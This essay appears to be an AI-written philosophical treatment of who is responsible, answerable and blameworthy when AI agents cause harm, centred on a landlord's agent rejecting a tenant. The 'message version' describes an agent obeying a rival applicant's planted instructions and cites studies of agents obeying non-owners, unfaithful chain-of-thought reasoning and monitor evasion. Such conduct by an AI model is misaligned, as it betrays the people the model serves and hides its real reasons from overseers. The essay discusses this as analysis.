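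Defenders of the responsibility gap say that nobody in such cases had enough control or knowledge at the time. Porter grants this but argues that someone is still responsible. She starts from tracing, as in the case of a drunk driver who hits a child. The driver caused her own loss of control and then drove anyway. Similarly, the people who build and use autonomous systems decide how independent the systems will be, and go ahead knowing that they won't be able to steer or predict everything the systems do.

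Unlike the drunk driver, Jacinta didn't drive the car, so Porter has to explain why its behaviour should count as hers. Porter points to three features of delegation. The delegator deliberately starts the task (instigation), and the delegate does it in her place (substitution) and with her authority (authorisation). Instigation alone is not enough, since someone who sets up a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But when a delegate acts in someone's place and with her authority, it acts in her name, and Porter thinks the delegator has accepted the moral consequences by handing the task over.

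This leads to her tracing principle: the results of a delegate's behaviour are as attributable to the people who decided to delegate as if they had acted themselves. Their lack of control and foresight when the harm occurred makes no difference, because delegating involves giving up both.

Jacinta did not make that decision alone. Porter distinguishes two classes of delegator, whom she calls principals. Principals on the ground hand over the task, as Jacinta does, or as a commander does when launching an autonomous missile. Upstream principals are the regulators who approve the system for a particular use and the engineers who "bind" it, Porter's term for setting its goals, choosing its training data and testing it. The car replaces Jacinta at the wheel, but the way it drives reflects the engineers' decisions, so it is a delegate of both.

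Companies are not on the list. Porter allows that a company might act for moral reasons and have the right kind of control over its actions. But she thinks only its members understand what it is doing, so responsibility belongs to them, whether they act alone or in teams.

A harm can be attributable to someone who is not to blame for it. Porter's test for blame concerns how the delegators treated the people they put at risk. To escape blame, they must not have been negligent, and they must have considered the ethics of the risk as well as its probability, for example whether it falls on people who gain nothing from the system and cannot refuse it. Their purpose must also have been good enough to justify exposing others to the risk. Clearing a minefield might qualify, but a trip to the supermarket does not, because it is morally neutral.

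Many delegators fail this test without harming anyone. Porter follows Zimmerman in holding that they are no less blameworthy than those who fail it and do cause harm, though the latter are to blame for more things. If a delegator passes the test and harm still follows, Porter thinks pity is more appropriate than anger, but the harm is still attributable to the delegator. On her view, then, there can be a gap in blame without a gap in responsibility.

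### Does delegation do the work?

The philosopher Vincent Müller suggested to Porter that using such systems might just be more automation. Human delegates agree to take on a task and intend to carry it out, and a car does neither. Porter replies that a washing machine also runs unattended, but its makers and the person who chose the programme have already decided what it will do. An autonomous system has to determine much of what it does during the task, and a person doing the same work would need judgment. She argues that handing over that work is delegation, even if the machine does it mindlessly.

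She also thinks the language of tools and tool users explains too little. With it, we can say that toolmakers ought to absorb responsibility because of their role, but not why they deserve it.

The reply makes a good case for calling it delegation, but it is less clear that delegation adds anything to the case for responsibility. If Ana could foresee this kind of harm, Sartorio's principle already makes her responsible for it, without any appeal to authority or acting in her name. Delegation makes a difference only when she couldn't have foreseen that kind of harm, and in those cases the tracing principle is hard to believe. Suppose Carl, after twenty honest years, steals Ben's watch while showing him the flat. Carl was standing in for Ana with her authority, but few people would treat the theft as if she had committed it.

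Porter could say that Ana authorised Carl to show the flat, not to steal. But then Ana could say that she authorised her AI agent to find a reliable tenant, not to discriminate. To rule this out, Porter would need an account of how far a delegate's authority extends. That account would probably have to refer to what the delegator could expect, which would bring back the knowledge condition that the tracing principle was supposed to do without.

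It is also hard to say who counts as a delegator, and a principle that covered everyone who contributed to a system would be of little use. Porter excludes a computer scientist whose discovery ended up in the car, because the scientist did not prepare the car to replace a driver. This test works for purpose-built machines, but it is harder to apply to an agent that can write software and book flights as well as choose tenants. The developer prepared Ana's agent to replace people in almost any office task, perhaps without thinking about flats. The letting platform's staff gave it access to applications and let it send rejections, so they come closer to binding it for this purpose. It may be that no regulator approved it.

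*The risks of autonomous machines* also denies that there are responsibility gaps, but assigns blame differently. It argues that harms caused by autonomous machines can be blameless, and that when they are not, the appropriate blame is indirect and can go to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. The list does not include users such as Jacinta. Leaving users out is compatible with attributing the child's injury to her, but it fits badly with a test that can blame her for taking the car out for her own convenience.

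The account may also be too demanding. It seems harsh to attribute the child's injury to an engineer who did careful work on a sensor years earlier. Porter replies that attributability only opens the engineer to appraisal and to demands for justification. Given what was at stake, Porter thinks, the engineer should at least answer for her part in the decision to delegate, and *hence* for the harm. The reply depends heavily on that "hence", and makes the tracing principle easier to accept by weakening it. Answering for one's part in a decision is a modest demand, but under the tracing principle the injury is attributable to the engineer as if she had caused it personally, and someone who runs over a child has far more to answer for than someone who approved a sensor.

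The test for blame is even more demanding. People who drive themselves to the supermarket also put pedestrians at risk for convenience, and we don't blame a careful driver when a child runs out too late for her to stop. Porter thinks risks from machines are different, partly because being hurt by a machine may be psychologically damaging in itself, and partly because machines can fail in ways a human wouldn't. But suppose the car drives more safely than Jacinta does. It would be odd if she could avoid blame only by driving herself and putting pedestrians in more danger.

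### Moral entanglement

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) tries to explain why makers, unlike bystanders, owe something to the people their systems harm, without attributing the harm to the makers. If a military drone kills a child soldier, its developer may believe that such killings are wrong, may have tried to prevent them and may be as horrified as anyone. Smith's theory of responsibility would require treating the drone's behaviour as reflecting the developer's judgments, which Goetze argues would be unfair.

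Goetze compares the developer to a parent. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but they should apologise, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to misunderstand something about being parents. Bernard Williams gives a similar example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we expect him to feel a special kind of regret and to want to make things right.

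Goetze calls this relation moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where a person's own agency ends and something else's behaviour begins. An entangled person has reason to take on duties a guilty person would have, such as apologising, paying compensation or explaining what happened. Developers are entangled with AI systems because they choose the training data, decide what the system is rewarded for and judge when training is complete. Their profession also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harms. Users are entangled too, since how they use a system affects what it has to respond to. Ana might therefore owe Ben an apology and a second look at his application, even if the rejection was not her act.

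This is plausible about what Ana and the developer should do next, but the explanation is less convincing. If entanglement depends on uncertainty about whose agency was involved, a complete log of how the agent reached its decision could remove the developer's duties. Yet the parents' duty to apologise does not seem to depend on any doubt about who poured the gravy.

Goetze also holds that entanglement is stronger when the connecting role is more central to the person's identity. On this view, an engineer who loves her profession would owe Ben more than a contractor who did identical work for the money. It seems more likely that the duties come with the role, regardless of how much it means to the person who holds it.

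### What is Ana's in each version

Ben might want to attribute four things to Ana: the decision to delegate, the goal of finding a tenant, indifference to the risk of unfairness, and the act of rejecting him because of his benefit. The first two are hers in every version of the case, and neither is objectionable by itself. The versions differ over whether the indifference and the rejection are also hers.

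In the rule version, the particular act is Ana's. She decided to reject everyone on disability benefit, and Ben's rejection is that decision applied to him. It doesn't matter that she had never heard of him, just as a landlord who writes "no benefits" in an advertisement needn't know who will read it. The rule expresses what she thinks of such people, or at least how little she thinks she owes them, so the rejection is attributable to her in both senses. Using an AI agent changes little here, because her part would have been the same if Carl had applied the rule.

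In the goal version, Ana never decided to reject anyone for receiving a benefit. Porter's principle makes the rejection as attributable to her as if she had done it personally, but doing it personally would have meant holding the benefit against Ben, which she didn't do. If she had read that AI agents sometimes discriminate in this way and didn't care, Ben's rejection resulted from her judgment about how much fair treatment matters, which makes it attributable to her in the broad sense. The rejection expresses her character only if such indifference is typical of her. If she had no reason to suspect a problem, she contributed only a reasonable goal and a reasonable decision to get help, and attributing the discrimination to her would be a mistake.

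When Carl interpreted the same goal, the rejection expressed his view of people on benefits, but in the AI case it may express nobody's view. The engineers might be as dismayed as the drone developer. Unless the agent has a character of its own, which is a separate question, the particular act is not attributable to anyone in the strict sense. This could be some comfort to Ben, because nobody looked at his application and despised him, but he is still sleeping at his sister's.

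Ana is more closely involved in the list version, where her approval causes the agent to send the rejections. Like Anscombe's man at the pump, she doesn't know everything she is doing, but the agent had put its reason next to Ben's name, and she only had to read it. Rejecting the applicants at the bottom of the list is her act, but rejecting Ben because of his benefit is not quite hers, since she didn't know that was the reason. Her approval does show that she didn't think twelve people's applications were worth a few minutes of her time. Ben can hold that against her, even though it isn't contempt for disabled people, just as he could if Carl had drawn up the list.

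In the message version, the rejection expresses the rival applicant's character. He was willing to have every applicant on disability benefit rejected to improve his own chances, and the agent did what he wanted. In the strict sense, then, the rejection is attributable to him. Porter's principle would still attribute it to Ana because the agent was her delegate, but the principle is least convincing here, because the agent had stopped following her instructions and was following his. Carl would have stopped acting for Ana in much the same way if he had taken a bribe from the rival.

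The developer and the platform have less of an excuse than Ana, because they are more likely to know that this can happen. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents AI agents obeying people who were not their owners and disclosing sensitive information. The agents had email accounts and access to files, and twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks. Developers who know about this weakness and still sell an agent that takes orders from the text of an application have shown how much risk they are prepared to impose on people like Ben. Their indifference to that risk is attributable to them, even though the contempt was the rival's.

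### Google's AI summaries in a German court

German courts have started to decide whose statement it is when an AI system writes something false. LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court's judgment of 28 May, concerned Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the summaries for searches that combined their online shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summaries answered "yes", accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions, and linked them to unrelated firms. The first source listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

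German courts had previously treated search engines as only indirectly involved in what other websites publish, so they had to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the Munich court held that Google's AI summaries were its own statements. The summaries had their own wording and structure, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. If Google were not liable, the publishers might also have no adequate remedy, since they couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those websites had never made. The court added that Google had introduced the system and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

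The court issued an interim injunction against most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google is set to appeal, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, cites related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, the last of which may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In Vetrugno's view, the Munich court made control decisive, so a company's board can be accountable without understanding every output, as long as it can govern the system that produces them. Such a board controls the general arrangement, as a university department controls its automatic lights, but not the particular sentence that caused the harm.

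The ruling attributes the summaries to Google in law, but this does not settle whether anyone is morally responsible for them. The court didn't have to find fault, because causing the interference is enough under the rule it applied. To decide whether a company has adopted content as its own, German courts ask how the content would look to a reasonable average user. This test is a sensible way to protect reputations, but it doesn't establish what anyone at Google knew or cared about. The publishers' need for a remedy is a reason to make somebody liable, but it isn't evidence that they did wrong.

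In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues more generally that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired human writers would be liable for their mistakes, so excusing it when an AI system writes the text would reward it for replacing them. This is a strong argument about liability, but it doesn't depend on anyone at the company having acted badly. Goetze rejects strict liability as an answer to the responsibility gap for this reason, since it settles who must pay without settling what to think of them.

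LG München I came close to separating the two senses of attributability. Google could claim some protection for its freedom of expression, but the court gave this less weight because the opinion in the summary came from an algorithm and was not a conviction that anyone had formed. The statement was therefore Google's own, even though it expressed nobody's view. The goal version has the same structure if Ana is responsible in the broad sense for a rejection that reflects no one's opinion of Ben.

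A moral case against people at Google would have to rely on facts that mattered less to the legal outcome. The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. They reported that a search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. LG München I found that Google could have checked the summary against its sources and had not done so even after the complaints. Before the complaints, perhaps only the decision to offer the feature was attributable to anyone. The failure to check after 2 February is attributable to the people who handled the complaint or to those who designed a process that didn't require anyone to check.

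## Answerability: who can give the reasons?

Ben wants to know why anyone would treat his disability benefit as a reason to refuse him the flat. He does receive the benefit, so he can't complain that the information is false, as the publishers in Munich could about Google's summaries.

People could give Ben an explanation or a justification. An explanation would describe how the rejection came about: the agent read his application, found the benefit, treated it as a sign that he might miss the rent and sent him an email. A justification would give reasons for thinking the rejection was right. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey of AI research, according to which a justification "explains why a decision is a good one", whether or not it describes how the decision was made. A full record of the agent's calculations could leave Ben with no reason to accept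 the result. If his income had not covered the rent, Ana could have justified turning him down even if the agent had done so for some other reason.

Answerability calls for a justification. Kiener contrasts the answerable person with an eyewitness, who can report everything that happened without having to defend any of it. When people act for themselves, the same answer usually both explains and justifies what they did. If Carl says that he turned Ben down because people on benefits are trouble, he is describing what moved him and offering it as a reason. After delegation, the person Ben asks to defend the decision may not be the one who weighed the reasons.

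### Three questions for Ana

Ben can ask Ana why she delegated the choice of tenant, and why she set this goal, these permissions and these checks. He can also ask why he was rejected *instead of* accepted.

Ana can answer the first question in every version of the case, perhaps by saying that she had twelve applications to read and a full-time job. She can also answer the second, though how well depends on the version. In the goal version, she can say that she cared about punctual rent and a long stay, and that it never occurred to her to rule anything out. In the list version, she has to explain why she approved a list she hadn't read. In the message version, the platform's staff have more to answer for than she does, because they let the agent both read text written by strangers and send rejections.

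The third question is where the AI agent makes a difference. The table shows who could answer it.

| Version | If Carl does the task | If the AI agent does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ana and Carl | Ana |
| Goal | Carl | Nobody, unless the agent can |
| List | Carl, and Ana for signing unread | Ana for approving unread, but nobody for counting the benefit against Ben |
| Message | The rival applicant, and Carl for going along with it | The rival applicant |

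In the rule version, Ana has an answer, though a poor one. In the message version, if Ben ever finds the rival, the rival can say that he wanted to improve his own chances. The other two versions are harder. Carl could explain why he gave the benefit more weight than years of rent paid on time, but no person can give that explanation for the agent.

### Reasons that were never Ana's

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a similar case in which Herbert, an HR executive, rejects a job applicant because an accredited AI system recommended it. Herbert reasonably believes that the system is fair, but it is biased against Black women. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is effectively a messenger and is not answerable for the discrimination, because he can say why he followed the recommendation but not why the system produced it.

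The inference from what Herbert can't explain to what April can't ask is too quick, since people can owe a justification they don't have. A better argument concerns whose judgment the justification would have to support. In Hubbs's example, it makes sense to ask the person with a racist aversion to justify it because the aversion is theirs. In the goal version, Ana never judged that a disability benefit outweighs a good payment record. If Ben asks why she held his benefit against him, she can reject the question, much as Anscombe's man at the pump can when asked why he is poisoning the household.

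If that is right, better information won't make Ana answerable. Even if the agent's log is complete and accurate and she reads every line, she would know the agent's reason as she might know Carl's, and knowing a reason doesn't make it hers. A later decision could make her answerable. Once Ben has complained, Ana has to choose whether to let the rejection stand. If she does, he can ask why *she* is refusing him the flat, though this helps him only if nobody else has moved in.

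Kozlovski sees a further problem that would remain even if Ana adopted the agent's reasons as her own. An answer to Shoemaker's "instead of" question has to compare the options. In Kozlovski's example, an AI meal planner chooses a banana over a pear and gives the banana's creaminess as the reason. The user points out that the pear's sweetness was a reason to choose the pear, but never learns why creaminess counted for more. A note telling Ben that benefits indicate risk would be incomplete in the same way, because it would leave out his payment record and everything about the other eleven applicants.

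Sometimes no comparison would settle the matter. The philosopher Joseph Raz describes someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Choosing between several good tenants might be like that, and even Carl could say only that he had to pick one. But Ben lost because of a bad reason, not because he was in a close contest with other good applicants. Kozlovski thinks a simple explanation may be enough for deciding whom to blame, because the main thing is to rule out clearly wrong reasons. A truthful line saying the benefit counted against him would give Ben most of what he needs to challenge the decision.

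### Whether stated reasoning can be trusted

It may be hard to get a line like that and know that it is true. Many AI agents write out steps of reasoning before they act, known as a chain of thought, and the platform could forward these to Ben. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning mentions what actually influenced a model. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1, both from early 2025. Kozlovski quotes another 2025 paper, in which Barez and colleagues warn that a convincing chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its output, and that this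 is "not a rare anomaly".

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports more encouraging results with harder tasks. If a model can't complete a task without writing down intermediate steps, those steps are much more likely to reveal what it is doing. But counting a benefit against someone doesn't require a long calculation, so Ben's case is closer to the hint experiments.

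*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) treats the evidence of unfaithful reasoning as grounds for assessing the reasoning a model writes before its verdict separately from the justification it gives afterwards. The method rates a justification by how well it withstands scrutiny, whichever moral theory it relies on. A justification could do well on this test without playing any part in the verdict. An agent that rejected Ben because of his benefit might later produce a respectable paragraph about his short time in his current job. Carl could invent the same excuse, but he would be lying about a judgment he had made, whereas Ana could pass on the agent's paragraph in good faith.

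### What the affected person can demand

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) assumes that only humans can be responsible and gives two reasons to require that they be able to explain what they do with AI. The familiar reason is that responsible people should know what they are doing, which includes understanding their instruments. The other, which is his starting point, is that people affected by a decision can rightfully demand reasons for it. Suppose a judge lengthens a prison sentence on an AI system's recommendation and can't say why the system recommended it. She doesn't fully know what she is doing, and she also fails the prisoner, who is entitled to an explanation. Technical tools for interpreting AI matter because they help people like her give that explanation.

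Coeckelbergh thinks users of AI need only explain what is relevant to the person asking, ideally after finding out what such people want to know. They don't have to give a complete causal history, since people rarely give one another that. Where decisions come too fast for anyone to give reasons, as in high-frequency trading, he thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation.

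On this view, Ben has a claim to reasons regardless of what Ana knew, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone had reasons to give. Under Coeckelbergh's argument, Ana has an earlier duty, which applies when she decides whether to hand the choice to an agent whose decisions she may be unable to defend. If she can't explain why Ben lost the flat, she has to explain why she chose an arrangement that left her unable to do so.

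Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, objects that Coeckelbergh directs the demand for reasons to a human proxy. He builds on what John Danaher calls the severance problem, in which automation cuts the connection between what people do and what happens to them, a connection they need for a meaningful life. Tigard thinks everyday failures to find out why a device did something have a similar effect. Following McKenna, he describes holding someone responsible as a conversation in which one person acts, another challenges them and the first gives an account. If a human proxy answers for a machine, the person challenging the machine never has that conversation with it. He therefore proposes building some devices to recognise and respond to demands for answers. When the lights dim in an elderly woman's house, she could ask her robotic assistant why and learn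 that she sleeps better if night-time conditions begin at seven.

Tigard doesn't claim that devices have reasons as people do, and he has in mind assistants that people use regularly. His proposal suits the woman better than it suits Ben, because she wants to understand what is going on in her home, whereas Ben wants someone to defend the rejection or take it back. A reply from the agent might inform him, but it would be an answer in the full sense only if the agent had judgments about reasons, or at least the functional equivalents that *Should Care Robots Answer?* considers. *Find the Gap* is sympathetic to both Coeckelbergh and Tigard but directs the demand to the humans behind the system, because they can appreciate moral considerations and do better in future.

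### Strict answerability and the lorry driver

Kiener argues that people can be answerable even for harms that reflect no judgment of theirs. He calls this *strict moral answerability*, after strict offences in law, which require no fault. On his account, two conditions are together enough to make someone answerable for a harm:

- They caused the harm or contributed causally to it.
- They had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

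His main example is Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child. Kiener stipulates that the driver was not negligent and could not have foreseen the accident. But anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, so the driver meets both conditions. The child's parents can demand that he tell them what happened, describe the precautions he took and acknowledge his part. They can demand this even if they already know he did nothing wrong, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

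Shoemaker reaches the opposite verdict, that the driver is not answerable for the child's death. On his theory, an outcome reflects a person's judgment if they stand by their reasons for producing it, or if it makes sense for them to revise how they make decisions so that it doesn't happen again. The driver had no reason to hit a child, and since he drove carefully, he has nothing to revise.

Kiener starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when you fail to do it. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today and don't, you have a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising, even if you were justified in staying at home. The driver took every reasonable precaution, so in one sense he fully met his obligation, but the precautions were supposed to prevent an accident and didn't.

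Kiener then asks what the driver's next best option is. If he shrugs and says it was just bad luck, he treats the family with disrespect, which harms them again. If he answers their questions, he avoids this and accepts that the accident has given them a claim on him. Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains what we expect of the driver, though he says the argument is not conclusive.

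A rival explanation seems at least as good. The driver's shrug after the accident is a new act, and it reflects his judgment about what he owes the family. Shoemaker could therefore hold him answerable for the shrug but not for the death. Goetze's idea of moral entanglement could explain why the driver owes the family more than a passer-by would. To rule this explanation out, Kiener would have to show that the driver owes an answer for the death itself, not just a decent response to it.

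Shoemaker also objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) repeat Kiener's reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no chance to respond at the moment of the accident, but he had earlier chances to check his brakes and watch his speed, and the reasons for doing so were reasons against hitting anyone. This is a good reply as far as the precautions go, because it shows why the parents can ask about his brakes and speed. But he still can't tell them why he hit the child instead of missing her.

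### Answering for an AI agent

Baum and colleagues apply strict answerability to a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She can't review every message without losing the benefit of delegating. They want her to give the agent an agenda in advance that sets out its purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should take into account and when it should consult her. She should then read its logs and revise the agenda.

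If the agent keeps declining a student's requests for supervision, the student can demand an answer from the leader, even if the leader can't reconstruct how the agent weighed the requests. The leader has to say whether the agenda was adequate to her role and whether she inspected the results carefully enough. She owes this answer even if she did everything right. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider owes an answer too.

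Ana is in a similar position. She contributed to Ben's rejection, and people who let flats are presumably obliged to guard against unfair discrimination. Strict answerability would therefore apply to her in all four versions. But in the goal version she could tell Ben only why she delegated, why she didn't mention fairness and why she never looked at the results. She couldn't tell him why his benefit outweighed his payment record.

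Kiener could reply that she doesn't have to, because answering sometimes requires only acknowledging one's responsibility or apologising. That is hard to reconcile with his own definition, on which answering for something means giving one's justificatory reasons for it. Tigard also counts apologies as answers, and one of his examples illustrates the problem. Someone asks a friend why she always chews with her mouth open, and she replies that she is sorry, she has a cold. The cold explains why she does it, but the apology alone would not have.

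An assurance of care is more plausibly an answer than an apology is. If Ana says that she tried the agent on made-up applicants before using it, she is giving her reasons for thinking the arrangement was safe, and Ben can dispute them. If she apologises instead, she tells him that she takes his loss seriously and doesn't stand by what happened, which he may well want more than reasons. Baum and colleagues seem to recognise this difference, since they list several replies that engage with the demand for reasons, including justifications, excuses and denials, and turn to acknowledgement or apology when none of these is available.

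*Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener 2025) draws on criminal-law rules that put the burden of proof on the defendant. The comparison fits the assurance of care well, because Ana has to show Ben that she took care, and he shouldn't have to find out what she did wrong.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of answerable people. Those answerable for a crash by an autonomous vehicle may include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the user. In one of his examples, Carol has written software that speeds the vehicle up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The vehicle skids and crashes only because of the software and the tyres together, and Kiener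 holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash.

Following Zimmerman, he denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. The size of someone's contribution may affect how strong their obligation to answer is, or whom it is reasonable to ask first, but a person is either answerable or not. He doesn't hold people answerable if their contribution never took effect. If Dan's settings cause a crash, Carol isn't answerable merely because a fault in her backup system would otherwise have caused it.

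This leads to a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold everyone answerable but arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. One way out is for somebody to volunteer. The usual objection is that people can't create responsibility just by declaring that they take it. Kiener can reply that the volunteer was already answerable and is only giving others permission to single them out. A senior manager at the letting platform could volunteer to answer for every rejection its agent sends.

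How many people are answerable depends heavily on who had an obligation to guard against the harm. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it. This assumption is plausible for the platform's staff, who know that the agent chooses between applicants. Like Porter's tracing principle, it is harder to apply to an engineer who worked on a general-purpose agent.

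Even if all these people are answerable, Ben may not get the answer he wants from any of them. The engineer can tell him how she tested the agent, the platform's manager can say why it sends rejections without approval, and Ana can say why she wanted help. However honest and thorough they are, none of them can defend counting the benefit against him. There may therefore be nobody to answer for the judgment behind Ben's rejection, though many people can answer for the arrangement. If Smith is right that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, nobody is to blame for that judgment either. This matters less if Ben mainly wants the flat, or wants the practice to stop, because the people who can answer for the arrangement can also change it.

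### Rights to an explanation in European law

European law gives some people in Ben's position a right to answers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the phrase about a right to an explanation of the decision comes from Recital 71, and that recitals are not binding by themselves. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR therefore contained no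 such right.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since interpreted the GDPR more generously. Its *SCHUFA Holding* ruling (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, gave the lender her score. SCHUFA withheld details of its method and said its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, people might have rights only against the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. By the same reasoning, the ranking in the list version might count as an automated decision even though Ana approved it, because she relied on it completely.

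In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Saying how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

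Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask the deployer to explain an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, including when a person made the decision with the system's help. The right applies to certain high-risk uses, when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, with the first now due on 2 December 2027. Because the right depends on the system being high-risk, people can't safely count on it before then. The listed uses include recruitment and credit scoring but not private letting as such, so Ben might qualify only if the agent was assessing his creditworthiness.

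The United States has no general right of this kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that lenders there must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and that Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 2027.

Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, Ben might learn that the agent would have accepted him if he hadn't received the benefit. This would tell him what made the difference, but not why the benefit should matter. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the law should require justification instead of explanation. It cites guidance endorsed by the European Data Protection Board that calls for organisations to say why the data they use are relevant, and it identifies Berlin's data protection authority as the first to require a justification for automated decisions. Under such a rule, a landlord or platform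 would have to tell Ben what receiving a disability benefit has to do with paying rent on time. If they had to work that out before using the agent, they might discover that they had no good answer while they could still change its instructions.

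## Accountability: who can fairly be blamed?

Suppose Ana answers every question Ben asks, and he is still angry with her. His anger is fitting only if she showed too little regard for people like him, had enough control over what happened, and knew enough about it.

Ana meets these conditions for the rejection itself in the rule version, and the rival applicant meets them in the message version. The goal and list versions are harder because Ana didn't know that the benefit counted against anyone. If Ben can blame her in those versions, it is for carelessness, either because she chose an agent without asking whether it would treat people fairly or because she approved a list she hadn't read.

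Philosophers disagree about whether carelessness of this kind deserves blame. Unlike a reckless person, who knowingly takes a risk, a negligent person fails to think of a risk she should have thought of, so she may have had no bad thought or intention to be blamed for. Some philosophers conclude that negligence is blameless. But Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, points out that this conclusion would not be specific to AI. Someone who thoughtlessly leaves a ladder across a doorway would be blameless for the same reason. Most people do blame that person. If blame is a response to someone's regard for others, they are right to do so, because what people overlook often depends on what they care about.

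### Slight carelessness and grave harm

Ben has lost a flat. A case with a worse outcome helps show whether blame for careless delegation is enough. Ana lets a second flat to Omar, and the letting platform's agent also handles repair requests. When she set it up, she accepted a default setting that allows the agent to close duplicate requests without showing them to her. A help page explained the risk, but she didn't open it. In January, Omar writes that the boiler flame has turned yellow and that he keeps getting headaches. He had complained about the heating in December, so the agent closes his new message as a duplicate. Two days later he dies of carbon monoxide poisoning.

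If Carl had read that message and closed it, he would have ignored a warning that a man was in danger, and Omar's mother could blame him for the death. But the agent was handling repairs, so no person saw the warning. Ana's fault was skipping a help page, which considerate people do all the time. She is still accountable for delegating carelessly, but only slightly, and no one bears the serious blame that Carl would have borne.

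Sartorio's principle could make Ana responsible for the death as well as for the setting, because landlords can foresee that a neglected boiler might kill someone. But that wouldn't make her carelessness any worse. She would be slightly at fault for a death, and it is unclear whether that differs from being seriously at fault.

People judge one another partly by things outside anyone's control, a problem the philosopher Thomas Nagel called *moral luck*. Suppose another landlord, Farah, accepted the same setting on the same day, but her tenants' boilers work perfectly. Zimmerman would say Ana and Farah are equally blameworthy, although Ana is to blame for more. This seems right if blame depends on regard, since they showed the same regard for their tenants. Zimmerman's view also explains why Omar's mother can resent Ana while nobody has occasion to resent Farah. But it means Ana deserves only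 slight blame, however bad the result.

The alternative is to let results increase blame, as the law often does. In many countries, a driver who kills someone faces a much heavier sentence than one who drove just as badly and hit nobody. But then the blame Ana deserves depends on the condition of a boiler she had no particular reason to worry about.

Moral luck matters less for the people who set the default. Suppose the setting hides a fatal warning once a year in every 50,000 homes. Ana runs a tiny risk because only one tenant is affected. A manager who applies the same setting to 100,000 homes should expect two deaths a year, and can't call them bad luck. The same inattention is a slight fault in Ana but a serious one in the manager, so some of the missing blame may belong to the platform.

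Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a *control gap* as a difference between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. The repair agent decided whether anyone saw Omar's warning, but didn't treat a dangerous boiler differently from a cold radiator. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a "duty of moral control", which the manager seems to have neglected.

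### The retribution gap

Omar's mother may want someone punished. Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that as machines cause more harm, people will increasingly look for a culpable wrongdoer and find none.

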